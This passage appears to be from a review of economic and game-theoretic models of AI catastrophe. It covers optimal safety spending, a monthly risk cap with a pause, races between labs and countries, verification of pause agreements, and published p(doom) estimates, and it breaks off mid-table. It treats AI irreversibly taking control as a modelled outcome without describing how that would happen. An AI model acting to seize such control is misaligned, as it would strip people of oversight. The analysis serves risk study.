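u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) · βV, where c = y − x.

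Another dollar of safety spending costs u′(c) in utility. It also raises the chance of survival by −δ′(x), which is worth −δ′(x) · βV. Spending should rise until the two are equal. Multiplying both sides by x and rearranging gives

s / (1 − s) = η · δ(x) · βV / (u′(c) · c),

where s is the share of income that goes to safety. The elasticity η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Spending therefore depends on how well it works, how large the risk is and how much people value their remaining lives.

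To get numbers, Jones assumes that

δ(x) = δ₀ · [1 − φ + φ · exp(−αx)].

Without spending, the risk is δ₀. Spending can remove at most a fraction φ of it, and α measures how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. In the main case, δ₀ is 1 percent, φ is one half, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. A life is again worth 180 years of average consumption, γ is 2, and people discount the future by 1 percent a year.

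For a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, the published estimate of optimal safety spending is 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. The optimum is zero for a 0.1 percent risk, 8.3 percent of GDP for a 0.5 percent risk, and 23.2 percent of GDP for a 2 percent risk. If spending could remove only a fifth of the risk instead of half, the optimum for a 1 percent risk would fall to 5.9 percent of GDP.

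### A mistake in the units

These percentages are much too high because the model measures income by the decade but the value of life in years of consumption. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of income. Jones values removing the whole 1 percent risk at about 1.2 years of income, so removing a third of it is worth 0.4 years, a quarter of the cost.

Dividing the value of life by ten puts both in the same units, so the risk has to be ten times higher to justify the same spending. The table shows solutions to Jones's condition with and without this correction. The last three columns use different values for the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate.

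| Catastrophe probability without spending | Yearly spending as published (50% eliminated) | Corrected, 20% eliminated | Corrected, 50% eliminated | Corrected, 80% eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% of GDP | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 | 0 | 3.7% |
| 5% | 32.6% | 0 | 8.3% | 8.8% |
| 10% | 39.5% | 7.2% | 15.8% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 46.2% | 22.3% | 23.2% | 16.3% |
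| 50% | 54.5% | 40.1% | 32.6% | 21.2% |

After the correction, spending in the main case becomes worthwhile at a risk of 2.4 percent and reaches 1 percent of GDP at 2.6 percent. With the published figures, those thresholds are 0.24 and 0.26 percent. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with risks between 0 and 2 percent and random values for most of the other assumptions. Spending at least 1 percent of GDP was best in 65 percent of them. After the correction, any spending would be worthwhile in only about one simulation in six.

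People who think safety spending achieves little should spend nothing on it if the risk of catastrophe is 5 percent. If the risk is 50 percent, they should spend more than people who think the spending works well, because each dollar leaves so much of the risk in place.

Only the part of the risk that spending can remove affects how much to spend. In the corrected main case, someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 50 percent but thinks money can remove only one percentage point of it should favor spending nothing, while someone who puts it at 5 percent and thinks money can remove half of it should favor spending 8.3 percent of GDP. A high p(doom) is therefore a weak argument for a large safety budget without some reason to think the money would help.

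Jones's conclusion holds at lower risks if people care a little about later generations. Jones considers one future generation as large as the present population, and values each of its members' lives at twice the remaining life of an average American today. With that addition, the corrected model recommends spending 2.7 percent of GDP when the risk is 1 percent. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on catastrophic risks, even without special concern for the distant future. Jones's corrected model supports their argument for AI risks of several percent, but at 1 percent the answer depends on how effectively the spending reduces the risk.

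In slides from October 2025, Jones calls a smaller budget of $100 billion, a third of 1 percent of US GDP, easy to justify. Valued at $10 million each, the lives of about 350 million Americans are worth $3.5 quadrillion, so spending $100 billion once pays for itself if it lowers the extinction risk by about 3 in 100,000. That reduction is 0.3 percent of a 1 percent risk, or 3 percent of a 0.1 percent risk.

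Jones's main case assumes that the first $100 billion would lower a 1 percent risk by only about 1 in 100,000. It might well reduce the risk by more than that, because the world has spent so little on reducing existential risk that some of the most useful projects may still lack funds. Substantial spending could then be worthwhile at a risk as low as 0.1 percent, though spending a tenth of GDP could not.

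### Does fear of extinction weaken the case for prevention?

In Jones's model, a larger removable risk justifies more spending on safety. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) argues that acknowledging a larger danger can instead reduce this spending, because people who expect the world to end have less reason to invest in the future, including in preventing the catastrophe.

Their model has a yearly chance m that any one person dies and a yearly chance M that humanity dies out. A selfish person multiplies next year's welfare by (1 − m)(1 − M), so both risks reduce the weight they give the future in the same way. Someone who cares about their descendants as much as themselves discounts less for their own death, because their children can still enjoy the future. If births exactly replace deaths, m drops out and the factor becomes 1 − M. Extinction would kill the children too,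 so M raises the discount rate however much people care about their families.

This part of the argument is sound and applies to long-term investments in general. Whether it applies to preventing extinction depends on how prevention changes M. Suppose welfare stays constant and people discount the future by 2 percent a year for other reasons. The table gives the value of two permanent safety improvements, measured in years of present welfare.

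| Yearly extinction hazard | Value of halving the hazard | Value of cutting it by 0.1 percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |
| 1% | 6.7 years | 1.1 years |
| 3% | 8.6 years | 0.4 years |
| 10% | 6.0 years | 0.07 years |

Growiec and Prettner are right that a safety program is worth less in a more dangerous world if it removes a fixed number of percentage points from the risk. Thorstad's argument about existential risk has the same structure. But if the program removes a fixed proportion of the risk, as in Jones's model and the timing models, its value rises with the hazard until the hazard reaches almost 3 percent a year. At that level, humanity would have only a 5 percent chance of lasting a century.

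Growiec and Prettner make an exception for interventions that people believe will lower the extinction risk. This exception covers nearly everything anyone would call prevention, so the claim in the paper's subtitle that acknowledging the risk reduces the incentive to prevent it is too strong. The paradox better describes people who see a large danger and doubt that anything can be done about it.

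The effect on impatience is also fairly small at ordinary discount rates. Growiec and Prettner say economic models typically use about 5 percent a year. Adding a 1 percent yearly risk of catastrophe would raise that to about 6 percent and lower the value of a constant stream of future benefits by a sixth. This can hardly explain why governments spend so little on preventing catastrophes. For AI, a more likely reason, suggested in Jones's slides, is that the companies building it do not bear the risk they impose on everyone else. Jones asks whether governments should tax AI chips and use the revenue to fund safety research.

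### A monthly limit and a deadline

Jones's planner decides how much to spend on safety before a single moment of danger. Gan models the period of development over which the danger builds up, and uses computing power instead of money as the resource. In Gan's model, a regulator promises that the chance of catastrophe will not exceed a set limit in any month, and that no stage of development will arrive more than a year late.

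The numbers come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, proposes four ways to slow the leading American companies:

- a temporary pause on improving frontier models;
- minimum shares of computing power for outside customers (70 percent, for example) and for published safety research (25 percent);
- a rule that only models at least nine months old may help with AI research;
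- a cap on each company's existential risk, for example 1 percent a month, with independent assessors to estimate it.

The AI Futures Project prefers the last option if governments can carry it out well, because it rewards companies for reducing danger by any means, not only by slowing down. The project concedes that a 1 percent limit is "enormously high". By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

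Its worked example concerns the takeoff, the period between an AI that fully automates coding and an AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all mental work. At full speed, the takeoff lasts 18 months, and there is a 75 percent chance that AI irreversibly takes control. Careful regulation lowers this to about 40 percent. Gan takes the one-year deadline from the estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. The AI Futures Project offers the takeoff and risk figures "for the sake of example" and stresses that it is uncertain about them.

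Gan's hazard at any moment is

[h(F) + k(F) · speed] · exp(−S).

Here F is the capability of the best AI model, h is the danger of operating it, and k is the danger of each advance. h and k correspond to the state and transition risks in earlier models. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding 0.69 to it halves every later hazard.

At full speed, the lab in Gan's scenario spends half its computing power on improving its models, 5 percent on safety research and the rest on serving customers. Its total computing power doubles every six months. Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a one-year pause at the start, with computing power held constant, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. At this productivity, a month of research at the usual 5 percent share removes 8.3 percent of all later danger. The fitted productivity is defined as 1, so at 0.5 the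 same research produces half as much knowledge.

The monthly risk limit is 4.92 percent, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. At full speed, the lab would exceed this limit after 13 months. Three-quarters of the total risk comes in the last three months, when AI advances fastest and is most capable.

### Learning first, then repeating the development path

The monthly risk limit and the deadline can conflict. Without any safety research, operating the final model would carry about 57 times the permitted hazard, so research has to halve the hazard almost six times. At the fitted research productivity, with all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and all of them together take 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months, the original 18 plus 12 of delay. If productivity is below 0.57 (17.2/30) of its fitted value, no policy can meet both the limit and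 the deadline.

This minimum assumes that the lab does only safety research for 30 months, which would leave it without the final model. Gan therefore looks for a policy that also develops the AI. Under this policy, the lab stops improving its models for the first year and puts all its computing power into safety. It then follows the original 18-month development path, one year late.

After the delay, the lab has four times as much computing power as it had a year earlier, so it can run the second stage at the original pace with an eighth of its total instead of half. The other seven-eighths can go to safety research while development continues.

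Advancing to the final model at full pace is twice as hazardous as merely operating it, so the lab needs one more halving of the hazard than the minimum calculation includes. This requires 4.74 units of S, and at the fitted productivity the policy would produce 6.85 over the 30 months. The lab can therefore keep both promises under this policy only if productivity is at least 4.74/6.85, or 0.69, of the fitted value. Gan leaves open whether some other policy could succeed between 0.57 and 0.69.

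The probability of catastrophe over the whole takeoff is 8 percent at a productivity of 0.69 and 2 percent at the fitted productivity. Customers get no service for 30 months, so they lose all of the value of AI services over the first two years and 13 percent over five years. The five-year loss is modest because computing power keeps growing, so most of the value comes after service resumes.

Better evidence about safety research would let the lab keep the promises with less loss to customers. A regulator who could rule out productivity below the fitted value could require only 7.5 months of initial study and leave the lab some computing power for customers afterwards. Customers would then lose 4.1 percent of the value over five years. The probability of catastrophe would be 8 percent instead of 2 percent, because the lab would do only as much safety research as the limit requires.

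The commercial assumptions are less convincing. Gan assumes that the lab keeps doubling its computing power every six months during two and a half years without revenue from customers. If investors would not fund that, the lab would have less computing power when development resumed, and the policy would require higher safety productivity.

The policy also relies on early research remaining useful for later models. If half the knowledge became obsolete during the takeoff, the required productivity would rise from 0.69 to 1.07, above the fitted value. Bostrom's advice to pause after AGI exists depends on safety research working better with more advanced systems. In Gan's scenario, a threefold rise in research productivity does not by itself make a later pause better. If half the knowledge also becomes obsolete, the best time for a one-year pause moves to the ninth month, but waiting until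 then lowers the final risk only from 30 to 27 percent.

### What a monthly limit leaves out

The monthly limit alone doesn't guarantee a low total risk, because a hazard of 4.92 percent in each of 30 months would add up to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. Learning first leaves a much lower risk because the hazard is far below the limit for most of that time.

Gan also considers a lab that develops at full speed until it reaches the limit, then slows down just enough to obey it and moves the spare computing power into safety research. At the fitted productivity, this lab also finishes within the deadline, but its probability of catastrophe is 64.5 percent, about 30 times that of the other lab, which obeys the same limit.

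If safety research is weak, the monthly risk limit can increase the probability of catastrophe. Suppose its productivity is a quarter of the fitted value and the full-speed risk is still 75 percent. The second lab then falls 52 months behind schedule, and its catastrophe probability rises to 95 percent because it spends so long operating dangerous models just below the limit. Requiring minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety instead would lower the risk by 15 percentage points, and the delay would still be one year.

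A regulator can also check computing shares more easily than risk. The AI Futures Project expects companies to press assessors for low estimates, and warns that a government could use subjective assessments to punish a company it dislikes. Gan assumes that the regulator can observe the hazard exactly, but in practice the regulator would have to apply a 4.92 percent limit to an estimate of the hazard.

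### Why the required productivity stays the same

Gan repeats the calculation for full-speed catastrophe probabilities of 25, 10 and 5 percent. The required productivities are still 0.57 for any policy and 0.69 for learning first. This result follows from how Gan sets the limit, and doesn't mean that p(doom) has stopped mattering.

The amount of safety knowledge the lab needs depends on the ratio of the final model's hazard to the monthly limit. Gan sets the limit so that the lab uses exactly one year of delay if it slows down only when it must. A lower probability of catastrophe reduces the hazard at every stage by the same proportion, so the limit falls by that proportion too. The ratio stays at 57, and the lab still has to halve the hazard almost six times in 30 months.

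A regulator who wrote a fixed number into law would get a different result. Gan doesn't study that case, but the last column of the table applies the same formulas to it.

| Catastrophe probability at full speed | Gan's monthly limit | Productivity needed to learn first | Risk left at that productivity | Productivity needed if the limit stays at 4.92% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 4.92% | 0.69 | 8% | 0.69 |
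| 25% | 1.02% | 0.69 | 1.7% | 0.46 |
| 10% | 0.37% | 0.69 | 0.6% | 0.32 |
| 5% | 0.18% | 0.69 | 0.3% | 0.21 |

With a fixed limit, the assumed probability matters a great deal. If the limit stayed at 4.92 percent and the full-speed risk were 5 percent, a lab with the fitted productivity could develop AI at full speed without ever exceeding the limit. If a regulator made the opposite mistake and set a limit of 0.18 percent when the true full-speed risk was 75 percent, even the first model would exceed it, and later research could not undo the breach.

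Adjusting the limit makes the promises equally feasible at every probability, but some are still more worthwhile than others. The policy reduces customers' five-year services by 13 percent in every row, while it lowers the catastrophe probability by 67 percentage points in the top row and by less than 5 in the bottom one. Gan reports risk and lost services separately and doesn't say how much service is worth giving up for a given reduction in risk. Jones models that tradeoff.

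### How productive is safety research?

When the monthly risk limit changes with the assumed risk, whether it can be met depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing AI so that risk prevention has time to keep up. How much time it needs also depends on how productive the research is.

Gan's fitted value is optimistic compared with those in the timing models. Removing 8.3 percent of the danger each month amounts to 64 percent a year, whereas Binder's example and many of Bostrom's assume 10 percent a year. Safety research might go much faster once AI can automate coding, but Gan gets the figure from the AI Futures Project's guess that regulation could lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent, rather than from any record of what research has achieved.

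If research at the usual 5 percent share removed only 10 percent of the danger a year, its productivity would be about a tenth of the fitted value. Meeting the 4.92 percent limit would then take at least 14 years, even if all computing power went to safety. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) likewise expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China.

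## Whether anyone can choose the pace when rivals compete

Several companies and at least two countries are developing advanced AI, and each has to consider what the others will do if it waits. As a result, there may be no one who can choose the pace that would be best for everyone.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* shows how much earlier competing companies can launch AGI than a planner would. Let p be the probability of catastrophe, D the loss each of two rivals would suffer, and I the cost of launching. A company with no rival counts only its own loss and launches once AGI is worth (I + pD)/(1 − p). The planner counts both rivals' losses and waits until AGI is worth (I + 2pD)/(1 − p). A company that expects its rival to launch if it doesn't faces the same risk of catastrophe either way, so D drops out of its decision. If the winner takes everything, that company launches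 once AGI is worth I/(1 − p).

The table sets I at 1 and D at 100.

| Catastrophe probability | Competing company launches when AGI is worth | Company without a rival | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 12.2 | 23.3 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 102 | 202 |

Suppose AGI is worth 5 and the risk is 10 percent. A company's expected payoff is −6.5 if it launches and −10 if it comes second, so it launches despite the expected loss. A company that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has even more reason to launch. If it thinks its launch would be one percentage point safer, it would launch even if AGI were worth nothing. Sharing the prize would encourage companies to wait, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* implies that the loser would need to receive about 48 percent of it before a competing company waited as long as the planner.

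These results depend on the rival being about to launch anyway, at the same risk. If the rival might also hold back, then holding back could prevent the catastrophe, so the size of the catastrophe matters again.

### When danger makes restraint possible

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, let each of two countries choose between careful and accelerated development. The country that reaches AGI first gets A and the other gets B. A careful country facing an accelerating one comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both bear an expected catastrophe cost of c. Accelerating is the better choice whatever the other country does if

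(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 25 percent, the left side is 20. If each country would lose 200 in a catastrophe, c reaches 20 when the probability of catastrophe is 10 percent. Both countries race below that probability, and above it neither gains by breaking a joint agreement to be careful.

Mutual racing also remains stable when the risk is above 10 percent, because in the model a second racing country adds no danger. With these numbers, if the second racer added more than 10 percentage points to the risk, a country would do better to hold back even when its rival races.

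*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds a similar pattern when two firms keep adjusting their speed. If the risk is low and the firms discount the future enough, they always race. If the risk is high, they can sustain a slower pace, because each firm's wish to avoid disaster also protects the other. If the risk is between two cutoffs, either outcome is possible.

Restraint also depends on what rivals can see of each other. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh study firms that decide when to permanently stop development. Competing firms develop at least as far as a monopolist would, and they can go further if each learns of the other's stop only after a delay.

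### How the number of companies matters

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety makes AGI less dangerous but slower to arrive. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, and the danger rises. Above a critical number of firms, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the winner.

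Let V be the winner's gain, L each firm's loss in a catastrophe and q the probability that AGI causes one. Reaching AGI is worth (1 − q)V − qL, which is negative once

q > V/(V + L).

But a firm that drops out still expects to lose qL when a rival builds AGI. If its own AGI would be no more dangerous than the rival's, winning is better than dropping out by (1 − q)V, so the firm stays in the race.

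An example much simpler than the paper's model shows how a critical number of firms can arise. Suppose V is 1 and L is 4, so reaching AGI has a negative expected value at any risk above 20 percent. Each firm's chance of winning is proportional to its spending on speed. Its risk is proportional to the square root of the share of its spending that goes to speed, reaching 50 percent when it spends everything on speed. If no firm discounts the future and each chooses its best response, n firms produce a risk of (n − 1)/(3.5n − 1).

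| Firms | Resources spent on speed | Catastrophe probability | Expected value of reaching AGI | Expected value if a rival does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 17% | 0.17 | −0.67 |
| 3 | 18% | 21% | −0.05 | −0.84 |
| 5 | 24% | 24% | −0.21 | −0.97 |
| 10 | 28% | 26% | −0.32 | −1.06 |

With three or more firms, each would prefer that nobody built AGI, but each keeps trying to build it first. In an article from the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Bueno de Mesquita suggests that this helps explain why companies call for rules binding the whole industry while investing billions in development.

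In the paper's model, giving firms more resources always brings AGI sooner. It can also make AGI safer when the number of firms is below the critical number, because firms spend some of the extra resources on safety, but more dangerous when the number is above it. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, instead of simply restricting computing power.

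Competition can also cause delay. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show that a company may deploy too late because it is waiting to learn from its rivals' experiments.

### How large the gap could be

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models the AI Futures Project's 18-month takeoff as a race between three labs. In this model, a rule shared by all three labs that maximized their joint payoff would stretch the takeoff to 69 months and lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 6 percent.

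Each lab slows down only if another month of delay removes enough danger. Under the common rule, a month is worth waiting if it lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.25 percentage points, which is the monthly discount rate, r. A racing lab requires a reduction of

N · r + k · (N − 1) · w,

where N is the number of labs, w is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain, and k measures how much an earlier finish improves the odds of winning. The first term is 0.75 points, because each of the three labs counts only a third of the danger its speed creates. The prize adds 7.5 points, for a total of about 8.3. Gan chose k to make the labs race at the assumed speed, so the 7.5 points are not evidence that commercial prizes are really this powerful.

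Removing the prize for speed would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent. Keeping the prize but making each lab count all the danger it creates would lower it to 33 percent. With two labs instead of three, the takeoff lasts about 28 months and the probability of catastrophe is 53 percent. With four, the takeoff lasts about 15 months and the probability is 81 percent.

How much the prize for finishing first matters depends on the assumed danger. If full-speed development carries a risk below about 12 percent, another month of delay reduces the hazard by less than 0.75 percentage points, and labs would go at full speed even without a prize. Below about 4 percent, the common rule would also call for full speed, so competition could add little danger.

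Safety rules that don't limit speed achieve much less than a common pace. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI. In Gan's model, raising the share of computing power that every lab devotes to safety from 5 to 25 percent lowers the risk from 75 to 54 percent. The risk would fall further if labs didn't respond by raising their research share from 50 to 75 percent.

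A single careful lab might not slow the others. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution, but in Gan's main case, a small slowdown by one lab leaves its rivals' speed unchanged. If the prize were smaller, they would speed up. If all labs published their capability research immediately, none could get ahead and they would choose the slow common pace, but foreign competitors could use the research too.

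### How long two countries can pause

A domestic rule doesn't bind foreign rivals. At the 69-month pace, a foreign program that started six months behind would take the lead after about 14 months. A country that wants to go that slowly therefore needs an agreement with its rivals, and Bostrom lists cheating among the ways a pause can fail.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how long an agreement between two countries to stop improving their AI but continue safety research could last. Gan assumes that each country can secretly resume development, and that the other can restart if it finds out in time.

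At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the frozen leader. But both countries keep accumulating chips, so a secret program started a year into the pause would need only 8.6 months, and one started after two years would need 5.7. The time to respond therefore shrinks even though the visible gap between the countries' AI stays the same.

Gan gives each country a value of 1 for surviving and 4 for full strategic control, which the two split equally if both pause or both race. The catastrophe probability is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if only one advances and 40 percent if both do. After development costs, a joint pause is worth 2.5 to each country and an open race 1.0. A successful secret advance is worth 3.2, while the country that stays paused gets 0.6.

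Inspectors make m findings a month on average, so they catch a cheater within w months with probability 1 − exp(−mw). A cheater who is caught ends up in the open race. Cheating doesn't pay if

exp(−mw) · (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0,

which requires mw to be at least 0.383. Monitoring costs each country 27m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from the joint pause, so m can be at most 0.056. The two conditions can both hold only if w is at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below that at month 18.9, and the agreement is no longer worth its cost.

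Monitoring can work as a deterrent without catching most cheaters. At the start of the pause, the cheapest monitoring that deters cheating would expose only 32 percent of secret advances in time.

Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If both countries also commit to the same safety research, the joint pause becomes safer and the agreement lasts until month 25.5. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040, would need an agreement that lasts 60 months.

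### Why a very high risk delays the agreement

The main example assumes milder risks than the takeoff scenario does. The next table compares the example with two cases that use the scenario's risks but keep the same payoffs for survival and control.

| Case | Catastrophe probability in an open race | Agreement is supportable |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 40% | From the start to month 18.9 |
| Full-speed risk of 75% | 80% | From month 6.1 to month 10.4 |
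| Full-speed risk of 25% | 28% | From the start to month 0.1 |

In the 75 percent case, an open race would be so dangerous that if a country caught its rival cheating, it would rather stay paused and lose control than restart. The rival knows this, so no amount of monitoring can deter it. With Gan's payoffs, restarting can be worthwhile only if the risk of an open race is below 70 percent. Safety research during the pause lowers that risk, and after 6.1 months the threat to restart becomes believable. Until then, the two countries would have to pause without a working deterrent.

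In the 25 percent case, the threat is believable immediately, but cooperation is worth less because it avoids less danger. The countries will therefore pay for less monitoring, and the agreement fails almost at once. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last until month 5.3.

### Slowing down alone

If the countries can't agree, a cautious leader can make a global catastrophe more likely. A monthly risk ceiling on the leader's own labs lowers the leader's catastrophe probability from 75 to 65 percent when there is no foreign rival, but if the follower is racing, the same ceiling raises the global probability from 80 to 97 percent. The ceiling slows the leader late in the takeoff, when its models are most dangerous, and gives the follower time to develop equally dangerous ones.

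Other ways of slowing down are more effective. If the leader pauses for the first 12 months but continues safety research, the global probability falls to 29 percent. If it devotes 5 percent of its computing power to capability research and 25 percent to safety throughout, the probability is 41 percent.

All of these global figures assume that the danger ends when the first country completes the takeoff, perhaps because its AI can stop the other country's. If the follower also completes its takeoff, the probability of catastrophe is 99 percent in a race and 94 percent after the leader's 12-month pause. Whether one country can protect the world by going slowly therefore depends mostly on whether its finished AI can stop other countries' AIs.

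### Which results depend on assumed payoffs

Gan's values for survival and strategic control are not based on evidence. Gan also assumes the monitoring cost, the development costs and the catastrophe probabilities in the main example, and assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond to a secret advance by the leader. If that response time also shrinks as computing power grows, the agreement could end at month 12.4 instead of 18.9.

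The closing date changes considerably under other assumptions. If computing power doubles every three months instead of six, the date comes earlier, at month 10.9. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind, no agreement is possible at the original monitoring cost. Doubling the full-speed takeoff to 36 months moves the date only to month 19.1. In every case Gan tests where there is some time to respond at the start of the pause, that time shrinks during the pause.

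The result also depends on what counts as losing. Gan assumes that a country loses its strategic position once its rival overtakes its frozen AI. But in the simulation, a leader that paused for the full 36 months while the follower cheated would still complete the takeoff first. If only finishing first matters, the follower's secret progress would not be decisive, and the agreement would not end because the follower needed less time to catch up.

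## Published probabilities put through each model

Many of the risks in these models are examples chosen to show how the calculations work. Forecasters and AI researchers have also published estimates, ranging from less than 0.01 percent to more than 99 percent. Each estimate applies to a specific question and period, so it usually needs converting before it can go into a model.

### The published range

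The lowest well-documented figures come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its participants were 80 superforecasters (people with unusually good records on short-range questions) and 89 experts. They wrote down the reasons for their forecasts, argued in teams and revised their forecasts.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Introducing LEAP* reports the 2025 results, in which experts put 23 percent on rapid AI progress by 2030 and 28 percent on slow progress. The Institute later corrected its account of this question, which had asked people to predict how panelists would judge progress in 2030, not how likely they thought each scenario was. The panel's forecasts of catastrophe come from the Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks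 from AI* (2026), a survey held from May 19 to June 10 of that year.

Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 of them answered the question in the table below. Samotsvety (2022), a group of forecasters with strong track records, polled 11 of its members. The AI Futures Project's 75 percent comes from a worked example, not a plain forecast. The highest figures come from individuals. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky at over 95 percent and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9 percent.

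| Respondents and date | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction (fewer than 5,000 people survive) | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | The same | By 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None given | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | An AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
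| Samotsvety, 2022 | Misaligned AI takes over, barring an earlier catastrophe | By 2100 | 25% |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | AI irreversibly takes control | 18 months at full speed | 75% |
| Yudkowsky | Existential catastrophe from AI | None given | Over 95% |

Forecasts also vary widely within the groups. Individual forecasts at Samotsvety ran from 3 to 91.5 percent. The five members who had not been deeply involved in effective altruism, a movement much concerned with AI risk, arrived at 14 percent instead of 25. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that 38 percent of respondents to the 2023 survey gave at least a 10 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task.

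The estimates depend on who is asked and how the question is worded. AI researchers' answers to one question averaged 16.2 percent, while the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard averaged 50.5 percent on an adapted version asked before the event. In the 2022 tournament's survey of the general public, the median estimate of existential risk fell from 5 percent to 1 in 15 million when the wording changed. The two versions offered different example probabilities, and one asked for odds instead of percentages.

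We can't tell from past accuracy which group to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Even if one group had done better, accuracy over three years might not carry over to forecasts for 2100. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were also the least worried. This may be because studying the subject makes people worry, or because worried people are more likely to study it.

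### What a figure has to specify

A forecast of catastrophe can include outcomes short of extinction. The tournament's AI experts gave a 12 percent chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, four times their figure for extinction. If the same ratio held for the 2026 panel, its 10 percent chance of catastrophe would correspond to an extinction risk of about 2.5 percent. In Jones's second model, with γ = 2 and no health gains, the largest one-time risk worth taking is 4.9 percent, so the planner would adopt AI at a risk of 2.5 percent but not at 10 percent.

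Probabilities of losing control to AI are harder to convert, because the models would count the same outcome differently. Suppose AI took over, left everyone alive and halved the value of their lives. Jones's planner would count this as half an extinction, so Samotsvety's 25 percent would enter the model as 12.5 percent. Binder's planner, who wants humanity to end up with an aligned superintelligence, would count the full 25 percent.

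The risk in the models is also conditional on someone launching advanced AI, whereas many forecasts include the chance that nobody does. Samotsvety put the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at 81 percent. Dividing its 25 percent takeover forecast by 81 percent gives a takeover risk of about 31 percent if such AI arrives. The group's direct estimate of the risk given AGI by 2070 was higher, at 38 percent, partly because it covered every kind of existential catastrophe from AI and not just takeovers. The tournament's superforecasters more than quadrupled their extinction forecast, to about 1 percent, when asked to suppose that AGI or transformative AI would arrive by 2070.

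It is harder to tell how much caution a forecaster already expects. Some members of the 2026 panel thought smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protective rules before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity. The panel's median expert gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. These forecasts are therefore lower than the risk of developing AI without restraint. The Harvard survey addressed this by adding the word "unimpeded" to its question.

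If a forecaster expects a delay before launch, using their forecast as the risk of launching today makes the recommended wait too short. Suppose someone puts the catastrophe probability at 5 percent because they expect ten more years of safety research before launch. With safety progress of 10 percent a year, launching today would carry a risk of 14 percent, and the optimal wait in Binder's model would be 26 years from today. Entering 5 percent directly gives only 16 years, because it treats the decade of research as already done.

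The probability of catastrophe also depends on the period a forecast covers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project with 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the skeptical group put it at 0.12 percent. Their estimates were much closer when they considered the next 1,000 years and a broader set of bad outcomes, so part of their disagreement was about when and how things would go wrong.

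### One probability, three yearly hazards

Jones's first model uses a yearly hazard, so a total probability must first be spread over a period. The table spreads a 10 percent risk evenly over the 74 years to 2100, over ten years, and over the 18-month takeoff in the AI Futures Project's scenario. Jones's planner never switches the AI on if the hazard is 1.67 percent a year or more.

| Period | Yearly hazard if the total risk is 10% | Years of use, γ = 2 | Total risk at which the AI stays off |
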